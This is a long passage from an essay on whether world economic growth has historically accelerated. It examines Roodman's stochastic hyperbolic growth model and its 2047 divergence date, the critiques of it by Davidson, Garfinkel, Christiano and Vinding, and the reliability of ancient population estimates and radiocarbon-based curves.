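*Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, a draft essay for Roots of Progress, contrasts two economists' views on whether the slowdown will last. Robert Gordon expects innovation to fade and growth to end, while Tyler Cowen expects the slowdown to pass. Jason Crawford sides with Cowen in *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*. He accepts that ideas get harder to find, but argues that people also get better at finding them. Growth accelerated over most of history, so this improvement must usually have outweighed the added difficulty, and he regards slowing growth as the aberration.

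This is a fair inference about the past. But humanity got better at finding ideas in large part because more people were looking, and earlier ideas had made it possible to feed them. Growth can accelerate again only if there is some other way to turn output into research. For a century, more schooling and a larger share of workers in research have kept research growing, and poor countries with few scientists can still add many more. Those sources can keep growth steady for decades, but each has a limit.

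Jones's model predicts that acceleration will end permanently if nothing replaces population growth, though income could still rise. With a constant population and a constant share of people in research, growth would fade slowly if φ is 1/2, as in the example above, but quickly if Bloom and colleagues are right about the American economy. With a β of 3.4, productivity growth of 1.5 percent would halve in about 20 years.

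A shrinking population would slow growth even more. StatisticsTimes projects that world population growth will fall to 0.5 percent by 2046 and turn negative by 2084. If the number of researchers then fell by half a percent a year forever, the yearly additions to technology would shrink so fast that their total would be finite. Starting from productivity growth of 1.5 percent, technology would level off at about twice its starting level if β is 3.4, and at about six times if β is 0.5. World output would eventually shrink, because fewer people each year would be using technology that had almost stopped improving.

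## Fitting the acceleration with random shocks, 2014 to 2020

Economic growth had been slowing for half a century by the time researchers interested in AI went back to the long-run record. They wanted to know whether history made much faster growth plausible. The answer depended on how strongly the size of the economy had affected its growth rate, and on how much weight to give the recent slowdown.

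### How strongly growth rose with size

According to AI Impacts, De Long's data suggest that growth rates rise "roughly linearly" with the size of the economy. Read literally, this means B = 1, so doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. But the group's own estimate of B is between 0.5 and 0.75, which means that doubling the economy multiplies its growth rate by only 1.4 to 1.7.

The difference is modest after one doubling of output but huge after fifteen. In Roodman's series, output grew by 0.0047 percent a year between 10,000 and 5000 BCE and by 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019. The growth rate rose about 780-fold, while output rose about 29,000-fold. If B were 1, the growth rate would also have risen 29,000-fold. A 780-fold rise implies a B of 0.65, which is inside the group's range. B also affects forecasts. Starting from 3 percent annual growth, output diverges in 33 years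 if B is 1 and in 67 years if B is 0.5. In his comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman warns against mistaking evidence against B = 1 for evidence against any B above 0.

AI Impacts said it had not examined De Long's estimates in depth, though they seemed plausible, and had not reviewed what economists had written about the slowdown. It was also unsure whether to give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent stagnation. It concluded only that history is consistent with extreme increases in the growth rate.

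The AI researcher Paul Christiano used the same record in 2014. In his graph of De Long's data, the doubling time of output falls from 8,000 years to about 25. He estimated that the growth rate had doubled, on average, with every 1.5 doublings of output, which makes B about 0.67. At 25 years per doubling, the next 1.5 doublings would take about 40 years, and each later doubling of the growth rate would take half as long as the one before. The sum 40 + 20 + 10 + ... is 80 years, which puts the divergence in the 2090s. The formula 1/(B × g) gives 54 years, because the growth rate in it rises continuously instead of in steps. Christiano did not consider such dates robust. He concluded that much faster growth should not be surprising, and that the slowdown since about 1960 might be a temporary departure like earlier ones.

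### Why shocks make curve fitting unreliable

Roodman's technical paper, which he dated June 2020 and posted publicly as a preprint in May 2026, gives a margin of error for B, which the other two analyses lack. He presents the result as an "outside view", a forecast based only on the long-run pattern, to compare with the conventional expectation of 2.5 percent growth or less.

Von Foerster and most of his successors fitted a smooth curve to size against date, which treats each departure from the curve as independent of the others. But an economy that loses a third of its people to a plague in one century starts the next century smaller, and if size drives growth, it also grows more slowly.

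Suppose an economy of size 100 grows by 10 percent in the first period, and its growth rate is proportional to its size. Without shocks, it reaches 137 after three periods. If good luck adds 20 units in the first period, it reaches 168, and if bad luck removes 20, it reaches 108. The 20-unit shock has grown to 31 units for the lucky economy and 29 for the unlucky one. Over many periods, this asymmetry produces a few histories in which growth takes off extremely early.

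Kremer's regressions were better in this respect, because they predicted growth in each interval from the size at its start. But he added a single random error to each interval's growth rate, whether the interval lasted ten years or thousands. Roodman points out that this is inconsistent. If such errors occur every five years, growth over ten years must have a different kind of error, because a shock in the first five years changes growth in the next five.

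To see how much this matters, Roodman generated artificial histories with a known B of 0.552 and tried to recover it with both Kremer's method and his own. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136 with Kremer's method and 0.05 with Roodman's. He acknowledges that the test favoured his method, because the histories came from the equation it assumes.

### A growth equation with random shocks

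Roodman's equation for the change in output Y over a very short time dt is

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × Y^(1+B/2) dW

Dividing by Y gives the proportional growth in that time:

(s × Y^B + δ) dt + σ × Y^(B/2) dW

The term s × Y^B is the familiar growth rate that depends on size. δ is a constant rate of growth or decay that applies at any size, and it is negative if, for example, people forget techniques or tools wear out. The last term is the shock, where dW is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero with variance dt, and σ scales the shocks. Each shock changes Y, and growth continues from the new Y, so the shock's effects carry forward.

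Most equations of this type cannot be solved exactly. Roodman chose the form of the shock term so that he could solve his by substituting X = Y^(−B) for Y. X falls as output rises, and reaches zero when output reaches infinity. The mathematician William Feller studied the equation for X in 1951, and economists later used it in finance. Its known solutions give the probability that output will go from any starting level to any later level over any length of time.

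The drawback of this convenience is that B now controls both the growth rate and the size of the shocks. With Roodman's fitted values, a typical yearly shock changes growth by about half a percentage point in 10,000 BCE and by about 10 points in 2019. In his annual figures, world growth stayed between −0.7 and 7.3 percent in every year from 1951 to 2019. The equation therefore implies a modern economy far more erratic than the real one. Roodman warns that the restriction may make the fit misestimate how random history was.

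Roodman's equation tracks only output, but he derives its general form from a model that includes people, machines and ideas. He illustrates the model with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output per year. Suppose that over a generation it invests enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling the labour, capital and education doubles output, because it copies the whole economy. Doubling the technology doubles output again, to 4. If investment rises in proportion to output, each input gains four units in the next generation and reaches 6. Output becomes 6 × 6, or 36, so it grows ninefold in the second generation after growing fourfold in the first.

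The standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, does not produce this acceleration because Solow assumed that technology and labour grow at constant rates regardless of output. Roodman objects that the model's steady growth follows from that assumption. In his own version, Roodman himself assumes that every input responds to output, which for labour has been false in rich countries for more than a century.

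### Data and estimates

Roodman's preferred data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He multiplied population estimates by income per person. For income, he used $400 in 10,000 BCE and Maddison's figures for the years 1, 1000 and from 1500 onwards. For the years between, he assumed that income rose and fell with population. He gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones because they are uncertain. He left out data from before 10,000 BCE partly because modern language arose only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, and ideas probably spread very differently before people could describe them.

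He also used only one observation per decade after 1950. Annual figures include booms and recessions that soon reverse. Output is high in a boom year and grows more slowly afterwards, so annual data can make it look as if size reduces growth.

Roodman estimated s, B, δ and σ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the actual record most probable. For each set of trial values, he calculated the probability of each observation given the previous one and the number of years between them. He then combined these probabilities and adjusted the values until the combined probability was as high as possible. The table gives the results for four versions of the data.

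| Data begin | Data after 1950 | B | Standard error | Median divergence date, starting from 2019 | Chance of never diverging, starting from the first observation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 BCE | every year | 0.52 | 0.03 | 2060 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 BCE | every decade | 0.63 | 0.04 | 2041 | 61% |
| 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 | 0.04 | 2073 | 15% |
| 10,000 BCE | every decade (preferred) | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2047 | under 1 in a billion |

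At a B of 0.55, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 47 percent. Roodman compared this fit with one in which the growth rate doesn't depend on output, and the second fit was clearly rejected statistically. The median date at which output becomes infinite in the model is 2047, with a standard error of eight years.

Under the preferred fit, the chance that output never diverges, starting from 2019, is about 1 in 10^69. In the equation, output can avoid divergence only if bad shocks shrink it so far that decay outweighs growth. With the fitted values, this happens below roughly $69 million a year, about a millionth of output in 2019. The probability is very little evidence about the real world, because the equation rules out the conventional forecast that growth settles at 2 or 3 percent. Roodman notes that his simulations allow for random events and imprecise estimates, but not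 for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form.

The last column shows how much these probabilities depend on modelling choices. If the data begin a million years ago and include every year after 1950, 98 percent of histories never take off. Roodman offers two possible explanations. One is that humanity was very lucky, and only the descendants of survivors are around to ask the question. The other is that the model is badly incomplete, which he says it surely is. It can't represent the Malthusian balance between income and population, and it assumes that growth worked the same way before and after the origin of language.

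### How well the equation fits

Roodman ran 10,000 simulated histories from 10,000 BCE. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories. This is weak evidence that the equation is right, because he chose its parameters to match that same record and the simulated histories vary enormously. In a smaller set of 20, one economy diverged by 3000 BCE and others had not diverged by 5000 CE.

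A harder test compares each observation with the range predicted from the one before it. If the equation is right, the observations should spread evenly over the percentiles of their predicted ranges, with no runs of high or low values. The preferred fit passes the test for evenness, though perhaps only because the sample is small (35 observations). It fails the test for runs. From 1820 to 1913, the observations climb towards the top of their predicted ranges, and from 1960 each one falls lower in its range than the last.

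Roodman then made the test stricter by fitting the equation only to data from before each observation. With data up to 1700, output in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of the predicted distribution. The observations for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, even though those fits include the early industrial revolution. The four observations from 1990 to 2019 are all low, so the equation underestimates growth in the nineteenth century and overestimates it in recent decades. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Roodman's former colleague Tom Davidson (2021) treats the nineteenth-century underestimates as evidence that growth rates jumped around the industrial revolution, as Hanson's account of separate eras implies.

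The estimates are fairly robust. When Roodman divided the output figures by a factor that was about 2.7 for 10,000 BCE and close to 1 for recent years, B fell to 0.49 and the median date moved to 2050. Multiplying by the same factor gave 0.62 and 2043. But these tests move all the ancient figures in the same direction, so they don't show how errors in the growth rates between those figures would affect the estimates. De Long's series, which ends in 2000, gives a B of 0.52, compared with 0.60 for Roodman's series cut off at the same year.

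The shortened series also shows that the forecast has moved later. The median divergence date is 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019, so the divergence was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019.

Davidson refitted the equation to data starting at later dates, from 2000 BCE to 1800. Every version eventually produced explosive growth, meaning growth above 30 percent a year, but it came later when the data started later. If the data began in 1300 or earlier, the chance of explosive growth by 2100 was above one half. He finds this unsurprising, since any model of this type will predict explosive growth if the growth rate rose on average over the period.

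Other measures of size give different divergence dates. For population, Roodman's B is 0.56, about half of Kremer's estimate of roughly 1, and the median date is 2175. For income per person, B is 1.70 and the date is 2028, but the fit is poor. If history started again in 10,000 BCE under that equation, income per person would more likely than not diverge by about 6800 BCE.

### How far behind the curve the world is

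At a growth rate of 3 percent and a B of 0.55, the simple formula puts divergence 1 / (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61, years away. In 2019, Roodman's median date of 2047 was 28 years away. For the formula to give 28 years, growth would have to be 1 / (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5 percent. Actual growth averaged 3.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019.

The forecasts differ this much because Roodman's equation calculates growth from the size of the economy, not its recent growth rate. In the fitted equation, 3 percent growth corresponds to an economy about a quarter the size of 2019's, or roughly the size of the world economy in 1977. Even 3.7 percent growth corresponds to an economy the size of 1989's.

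The table shows how sensitive the forecast is to the starting growth rate if B is 0.55 and there are no further shocks. The time needed to go from growth rate g to 30 percent is (1/B) × (1/g − 1/0.30).

| Growth rate at the start | Years until growth reaches 30% | Years until divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 85 | 91 |
| 3% | 55 | 61 |
| 3.5% | 46 | 52 |
| 6.5% | 22 | 28 |

Davidson made a similar correction to the full model in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. The original model predicts growth of about 7 percent for 2020 and gives it an even chance of reaching 30 percent by 2043. When he made the model start from 3.5 percent, the average for the previous two decades, that date moved to about 2075. With a start of 2 percent, the recent rate in the leading economies, the date moved to 2110 or later.

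Davidson explains the size of the shift by counting how many times the growth rate has to double. With Roodman's B, it doubles each time output grows about 3.5-fold. It has to double 1.8 times to get from 2 percent to 7 percent, and another 1.8 times to get from 7 percent to 24 percent. A model that starts at 7 percent skips the first half of these doublings, which take the longest. Davidson trusts the corrected versions more for predicting growth over the next few decades, although he admits they may overcorrect if recent growth has been unusually slow.

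The main problem remains after the starting point is corrected. Every row of the table assumes that growth will immediately start to rise with the size of the world economy again, which it has not done since the 1960s.

### Why the equation misses recent growth

Davidson attributes the equation's recent misses to the fall in births that Kremer and Jones also describe. In the larger model behind Roodman's equation, extra output leads to more people, but Davidson says this stopped being true in rich countries around 1880. He would therefore expect the recent misses, and he doesn't regard them as evidence against the equation's account of earlier history.

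This fits the timing well, but it also makes the account harder to refute. If low growth after 1880 doesn't count against the model, its support has to come from earlier data, which are much worse. If the condition no longer holds, the date of 2047 is not a forecast. Davidson accepts this and prefers models like Jones's for the rest of this century, unless something such as advanced AI makes the workforce expand with output again.

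Roodman thinks a feedback between ideas and output easily explains acceleration, but no equally simple theory explains why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a nearly constant rate for two centuries. Jones's theory attributes the constant rate to population growth, but American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s without a matching fall in the growth of income per person. Roodman concludes that steady growth might be a pause in the acceleration, lasting a century or so. Jones can answer that a rising share of people in research made up for slower population growth, though that share can't rise forever. He and Roodman therefore agree that the present growth rate may not last, but disagree about whether it will rise or fall. Davidson thinks it about 75 percent likely that population growth ultimately explains the recent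 steady growth.

The writer Magnus Vinding argues that the misfit is worse than it looks on an ordinary time axis. Under the hypothesis, growth depends on size, so he measures the misfit in doublings of output instead of years. The period from 1960 to 2019 is only half a percent of the time since 10,000 BCE, but it contains 3.1 of the 15.5 doublings in Roodman's series, or a fifth of the growth that the equation is supposed to explain.

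This also weakens Christiano's comparison with earlier pauses in the record, none of which is as strong a test of the hypothesis as the slowdown since 1960. In Roodman's series, output rose by just over half between the years 1 and 1000, or 0.6 of a doubling. With so little growth in size, even a strong effect of size would have done little to speed up the economy. Since 1960 the economy has become almost nine times as large, yet its growth rate fell from 4.9 percent in the 1960s to about 3.5 percent in the 2010s.

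Vinding suggests that a curve that peaks around 1960, with roughly symmetric growth rates on either side, would fit better, because useful innovations are finite and must eventually become harder to find. Growth did peak around then, but the symmetry is doubtful. In the early 1860s, when output was three doublings below its 1960 level, it was growing by about 1 percent a year. By 2019 output had passed eight times its 1960 level, or three doublings above it, and was still growing by about 3.5 percent. Growth also picked up again in the 2000s, after two decades at about 3 percent. The three doublings since 1960 show that growth stopped accelerating, but not how far it will fall.

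### Infinity, depletion and instability

Extending Roodman's curve gives world output of $500 trillion in 2037, ten times the level of 2007, and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Solow once pointed out that growing past every bound eventually is very different from doing so soon. Many economists would reject a model with such implications outright.

Davidson replies, much as Ord does, that a theory can work well within a certain range and fail outside it. Physical limits will eventually stop output from feeding back into faster growth, and he regards this as weak evidence that they have already done so. His reply defends the equation as a description of the past, but he doesn't say how close the limits are. They might stop acceleration at 5 percent growth, or only at several hundred percent.

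Roodman identifies three things the equation leaves out that would matter more as growth sped up. Inventions take time to spread, but in the equation each one affects the whole world instantly. A simulation with realistic delays would produce extremely large numbers but never infinity. People would also change how much they save and invest if the economy began to double every few years. Finally, production uses up energy and natural resources.

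To explore the last of these, he added resources to his larger model. They start out plentiful and renew by 0.1 percent a year, while production depletes them. The slow renewal at first helps growth, so the takeoff comes about a thousand years earlier than in the version with fixed resources. But once output soars, it uses up resources much faster than they can recover. Production in this model requires some of every input, so output collapses towards zero along with the resources.

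Roodman picked the rates of renewal and depletion for illustration, so the collapse is not a forecast. People in the model carry on as before while their resources vanish, a scenario he calls unrealistic, "one hopes". He uses it to show that a model can reproduce the historical acceleration without predicting infinite output, so the infinity in the simpler version is not a good enough reason to reject all models with accelerating growth.

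Roodman also concludes that in a model where every input responds to output, a small difference at the start can decide whether an economy takes off or decays. He ran two simulations that began with the same population but slightly different amounts of technology, capital and education, 0.03117 units in one and 0.03107 in the other. The first economy took off around 1800, and the second shrank for good. He therefore reads the divergence date of 2047 as a sign that world output could rise or fall dramatically, not as a prediction that it will become infinite that year.

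The conclusion follows from the model, but its relevance today depends on whether every input still responds to output. In Jones's model, higher income eventually reduces births, which breaks the feedback that makes Roodman's economies so unstable. The steady growth of the leading economies since the late nineteenth century, through two world wars and the Great Depression, fits Jones's model better. But the record up to 1700 showed little sign of the change in growth that came in the nineteenth century, so a long period of steady growth can't rule out another such change.

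## Is the evidence before 1500 good enough? The dispute from 2020 to 2026

Kremer and De Long took most of their ancient population figures from the same book, and Hanson kept those figures from 10,000 BCE onwards. In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that such figures are too unreliable to show whether growth was already speeding up before modern times. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he found almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend, and he thinks a single transition fits the evidence at least as well.

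Evidence from before 1500 matters more to this dispute than later evidence, because every theory of long-run growth has to account for the rise in the growth rate after 1500. Unlike most, Kremer's theory predicts that the growth rate had already been climbing for thousands of years because the population was growing.

### Where the ancient figures come from

The book is McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what he calls a single speculative paragraph. This is probably the paragraph in which population grows by nearly 50 percent in the fifth millennium BCE and by roughly 100 percent in each of the next three. Applied to 5 million people in 5000 BCE, those percentages give 7.5, 15, 30 and 60 million in 4000, 3000, 2000 and 1000 BCE. Kremer's table has 7, 14, 27 and 50 million for those years.

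The starting figure of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE is based on the population density of gorillas, about one per square kilometre. McEvedy and Jones reasoned that early humans ate more meat and so needed about ten times as much land each. If a quarter of the 68 million square kilometres within their range was habitable, there was room for 1.7 million people. McEvedy and Jones raised this to 4 million because humans later spread into the far north, Australia and the Americas, which doubled their territory, and because the weather improved. They checked the density against that of Aboriginal Australians. Other estimates for 10,000 BCE range from 1 to 10 million.

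For the year 1, McEvedy and Jones chose 170 million, although the five other estimates they cite average close to 300 million. Their main reason was their study of the Roman world. They also argued that the lower figure better fits the rising curve that everyone expects of human population, since the orthodox figure for the year 1000 was also 300 million, which would mean almost no growth in between. They suspected that an earlier compiler, Edward Deevey, had read his 133 million off a graph in much the same way. Because they chose 170 million partly to fit a curve, it is poor evidence for the shape of that curve.

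Kremer had considered whether the compilers' own theories might have shaped his data. He argued that McEvedy and Jones seemed to believe in a different pattern from his, in which population rises after a great technical change and then levels off until the next one. Their book does divide history into three such cycles. And if they filled gaps by assuming steady exponential growth, they would have hidden acceleration rather than created it. This is a fair answer to the charge that the compilers built his theory into the data, but the numbers could still be wrong for other reasons.

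Compilers' population estimates agree fairly well, but few are independent, so the agreement reflects copying more than accuracy. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, calls the data for the Common Era exceptionally good because estimates he calls independent for 400 to 1850 lie within 10 percent of their average. But Toby Newberry compared six datasets for *What We Owe the Future* and found that compilers mostly make small changes to earlier estimates, some of them 40 to 100 years old. HYDE 3.2, the series he prefers, is nearly identical before the twentieth century to the estimates of McEvedy and Jones, who relied on work from the 1940s. Newberry could not find out where the United Nations got its figures for the years before 1950.

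The economic historian Timothy Guinnane made the same complaint about the figures for individual countries in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2023). He warns economists against results that depend on McEvedy and Jones, whose population figures before 1500 he considers little more than guesses for most countries. Anyone who uses them also misses the improved estimates that other scholars have published since 1978. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a country's population from their impression of its economy, which makes the figures a poor way to measure economic growth.

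### What one wrong figure does to the growth rates

The case for acceleration before 1500 depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1, because it ends one period and starts the next. The average growth rate over a period is the natural logarithm of the ratio of final to initial population, divided by the number of years. The estimates rise from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1, which gives ln(42.5) / 10,000, or 0.037 percent a year. They then rise to 425 million in 1500, which gives ln(2.5) / 1,500, or 0.061 percent a year. Growth seems to have sped up by a factor of 1.6.

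| Population in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 | Growth per year, 1 to 1500 | Later rate divided by earlier rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million (170 ÷ 1.5) | 0.033% | 0.088% | 2.6 |
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% | 1.6 |
| 255 million (170 × 1.5) | 0.042% | 0.034% | 0.8 |
| 300 million (orthodox figure) | 0.043% | 0.023% | 0.5 |

If the true population in the year 1 was 1.5 times the figure in Kremer's table, growth slowed down after that year instead of speeding up. The growth rates before and after the year 1 are equal if the population was about 231 million, only 36 percent above Kremer's figure. An error in this figure changes the later rate far more than the earlier one because it is spread over 1,500 years instead of 10,000. For the same reason, the tenfold uncertainty about the population in 10,000 BCE has less effect, moving the earlier rate only between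 0.028 and 0.051 percent a year.

The result also depends on where the periods begin and end. Kremer ended the later period in 1600. If there were 255 million people in the year 1, the population grew by 0.047 percent a year from then to 1600, slightly faster than before the year 1. But if the earlier period begins in 5000 BCE, even the standard figures give growth of 0.071 percent a year before the year 1, faster than in the fifteen centuries after it. Most of the apparent acceleration comes from the extremely slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, for which there are just two guesses.

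### Garfinkel's tests of the standard series

Garfinkel then examined what the figures would show if they were right. He fitted an equation in which the growth rate of population P is a constant times P^B, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one observation at a time. B was not significantly above 0 until the data reached about 1750, although it was significantly below 1. With data up to 1700, the plausible range for B was roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

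That is a very wide range. Population rose about 150-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1700. If B was 0.5, the growth rate rose twelvefold over that period, and if B was −0.2, it fell by almost two thirds. The test is clear evidence against a growth rate proportional to population, but it can't distinguish steady growth from moderate acceleration.

Giving more weight to longer periods, as Kremer preferred, made B significantly positive for most of the record. Garfinkel found that this result came mainly from one period, 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without it, B was again not significant until about the Industrial Revolution. He also compared an exponential curve with a hyperbola with B fixed at 1. The exponential fitted better from 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution.

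Kremer's results for the full record look much stronger, but Garfinkel objects that any large and lasting rise in growth would produce them. If population hadn't grown at all before 1700 and had then grown at a steady 2 percent a year, a regression would also give a B well above 0, even though growth never depended on size. The full record is therefore good evidence against a constant growth rate, but not against a single lasting rise in growth.

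He also criticises the theory, reporting that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth with more recent data for one key parameter. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find shows how this could happen. In Kremer's generalised model, the scale exponent is 1 − (1−α)(1−φ) if researchers don't duplicate or inspire each other's work. If land's share (1−α) is one third and 1−φ is 3.4, the exponent is −0.13, so growth would slow as population rose. If land's share is a tenth, the exponent is 0.66 and growth is hyperbolic again. But the 3.4 comes from American research since 1930, and nobody knows whether it also holds for the Bronze Age.

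### Christiano on parameters and the years after 1500

Paul Christiano, whose 2014 analysis had favoured acceleration, replied in the comments. He provisionally accepted that nobody can infer much about growth between the years 1 and 1500. This removed one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration, but also one of the main pieces against it, since growth in that period was slower than a hyperbola predicts. He still had the evidence from other periods and his prior view of which explanation was more plausible.

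On that point, he thinks continuous acceleration has the advantage. An account with three eras has more adjustable parameters than a hyperbola, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. He also suspects that people take the three eras seriously only because of a traditional belief in an agricultural and an industrial revolution, and that this belief comes from the same sort of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects in the population figures.

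Christiano's strongest evidence comes from the period after 1500, when the data are better and the growth rate in Kremer's table rises about eightfold by the 1960s. As he says, a model with one constant growth rate for the farming era and another for the industrial era fits this rise terribly.

Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look the same. He sees no reason why growth during such a transition should follow the sum of two exponential curves, especially when new methods reach different countries at different times. American crops such as maize and potatoes also reached Europe and Asia at the start of the period, an unusual event that may have caused much of the population growth. The data are still not good. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at that time differed by up to 15 percent. The post-1500 climb therefore rules out an instant jump,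 which Garfinkel was not proposing, but does not settle whether there was a slow transition or a long-run trend.

They also disagreed about how to test for acceleration. Christiano would compare long stretches instead of running regressions on every interval. Suppose population grew fivefold from the year 0 to 1700. At that pace, it would have multiplied 13,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 0, far more than anyone believes. But the calculation includes the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, which may already belong to the transition. Christiano grants that if population only doubled between 0 and 1500, the same reasoning gives a hundredfold increase before the year 0, which is much easier to believe. The standard figures show about a 42-fold increase over that earlier period.

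This disagreement reflects a choice between measuring time in years and measuring it in doublings of output. Christiano expects the growth rate to rise once every so many doublings. Ancient history contains few doublings, so he gives little weight to thousands of years without acceleration. Someone who expects rises at random dates would weight each century equally and treat that long period as stronger evidence. Counting in doublings also gives more weight to the recent slowdown, as in Vinding's argument, and Christiano accepts that the slowdown should raise the estimated chance of further stagnation.

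### Roodman on the exponent and the errors

Garfinkel accepted Roodman's criticism that he had mostly tested whether B is 1, when the important question is whether it is above 0. He explained that his archaeological graphs were only good enough to tell B = 0 from B = 1, and admitted that switching between the two tests had made his essay confusing. He said that, given accurate data, he would call the hypothesis consistent with the record if B for 5000 BCE to 1700 was not significantly below 0.5. His own range up to 1700 reaches about 0.5, while Roodman's estimate for population over the whole record was 0.56. Garfinkel acknowledged that the two are close and that a better treatment of random shocks might reconcile them.

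Roodman also complains that nearly everyone in the debate compares models without stating what the errors should look like, but any curve fits any record if the errors can take any values. If a curve predicts no growth after 1950 and population keeps rising, every later error has the same sign, which shows that the curve has the wrong shape. Kremer did check his errors for such patterns, so Roodman thinks Garfinkel was too quick to dismiss Kremer's regressions as showing only that growth had increased.

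Roodman was nevertheless open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and even that all the episodes are in the past, but he thought the idea lacked a theory. A hyperbolic equation calculates the economy's next change from its present size. He knew of no comparably simple equation that produces long periods of steady growth separated by sudden accelerations. Garfinkel replied that a hyperbola is often the simplest curve that fits anything whose growth has recently increased, and that extending such curves tends to give bad predictions because the cause of the increase usually turns out to be a one-time change.

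### Reasons to believe in a single transition

In an addendum, Garfinkel explained that he leans towards a transition, even though the data don't settle the matter, because most prominent economic historians describe one. In Robert Allen's account, expanding trade raised English wages. High wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and England had cheap coal to run them. Growth that had begun with trade could then continue through invention, and the new methods spread abroad.

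The physical part of this argument is about energy. Before coal, nearly all energy for making and moving things came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water helped, but nobody could store or transport their power. This put a rough limit on output per person, which fossil fuels removed. But coal made little difference before the nineteenth century, so it can't explain the faster growth between 1500 and 1800.

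Garfinkel also points to where invention and growth happened. China had something like thirty times as many people as Britain but produced few of the key inventions of the period. In the twentieth century, South Korea at times grew about ten times as fast as North Korea, though the two had much in common apart from their institutions. If institutions can hold back one country that much, similar barriers might once have held back every country. Kremer's model doesn't predict which of several connected countries will lead, so these examples damage it less than they first appear to. But they do show that causes other than population can change growth rates enormously.

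China's population grew rapidly in the eighteenth century, which Christiano took as a possible sign that China was heading for an industrial revolution. Garfinkel attributes the growth to expanding markets and to American crops grown on land too poor for rice or wheat. By the estimates he cites, the industrial part of China's economy shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and real income per person fell by about a quarter. So a growing population is not always a sign of growing inventiveness. An earlier surge in China's population also ended without an industrial revolution. In McEvedy and Jones's figures, the population doubled between 1000 and 1200, whereas Europe's rose by roughly half between 1500 and 1700.

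Christiano answered that a few centuries are a short time in this kind of model. Roodman's equation allows shocks that shift a takeoff by 500 years or more, so China could have stagnated in 1800 and still industrialised by 2300. He also thought that the many differences between farming and industrial societies weaken the case for a sudden change, because many separate causes would normally arrive at different times and produce gradual change. Garfinkel replied that historians believe these changes happened within the same few centuries and that some caused others, though he finds none of the causal explanations fully satisfying.

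In a harder test of the theory, Garfinkel imagines the world of 10,000 BCE on a planet large enough for as many hunter-gatherers as there are people today. In Kremer's simple model, their technology would improve as fast as ours. If ideas get harder to find, it would improve faster, since they would still have the easy discoveries ahead of them. Garfinkel admits that this stretches the theory unfairly, but it isolates the theory's claim that population size matters more than writing, cities or science. Roodman defends the theory by arguing that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that larger populations can try out more of those too.

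The economic historian Anton Howes warned that total output figures can also hide real progress. Each improvement has a limited effect, since the tractor can replace the plough on each farm only once, and the effect depends on the size of the industry. A brilliant advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have shown in total output, because most people worked in farming. Invention could therefore have accelerated before 1500 without visibly raising growth, which is another reason the early record may be uninformative.

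### How radiocarbon dates become population curves

Archaeologists have tried to replace the guesses with measurements. The usual method assumes that more people leave more remains.

1. Laboratories measure how much radioactive carbon is left in charcoal, bones or seeds from many sites in a region. Each measurement gives an age with a margin of error, often about 50 years.
2. The amount of radiocarbon in the air has varied, so researchers convert each age with a calibration curve. The result is a range of calendar years, each with a probability.
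3. They add up the probabilities from all the samples. The total, called a summed probability distribution, is high in centuries with many dated remains.
4. They correct for the loss of older remains and treat changes in the curve as proportional changes in population.

Suppose archaeologists have 100 dated remains from one century and 200 from another a thousand years later. If the counts are proportional to population, the population doubled, which is growth of 0.07 percent a year. But if half of the older remains have rotted or washed away, the population didn't grow at all. The correction for loss can therefore affect the estimated growth rate as much as the data do.

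Radiocarbon calibration creates false peaks and dips in the curves, and small samples add more. Changes in how people live are a worse problem for this debate. Christiano doubts that the curves can track growth while people are changing the kinds of things they leave behind, as they did when they took up farming. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon evidence is almost useless for choosing between the two accounts.

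Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, tested the method on an invented population. It rose and crashed every 50 to 100 years, and its average size changed when the environment became richer or poorer. They drew 5,000 radiocarbon dates from this history, added realistic errors and built the curve. The booms and crashes disappeared, and apart from a couple of abrupt shifts, the curve showed only changes over about a thousand years. So a radiocarbon curve can show whether average population rose over millennia, but it usually can't show how fast people multiplied at any given time.

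Genetic evidence has a similar defect. It is used to estimate effective population size, which depends on patterns of descent and can fall while the number of people rises, for instance when one tribe wipes out another and then multiplies. Garfinkel had used such estimates in his research, and he agreed with a commenter that they are probably little use for estimating total population.

### Growth before and after farming

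The table shows growth rates for hunter-gatherers that Tallavaara and Jørgensen collected from radiocarbon studies.

| Region | Period | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | last 5,000 years | 0.04% |
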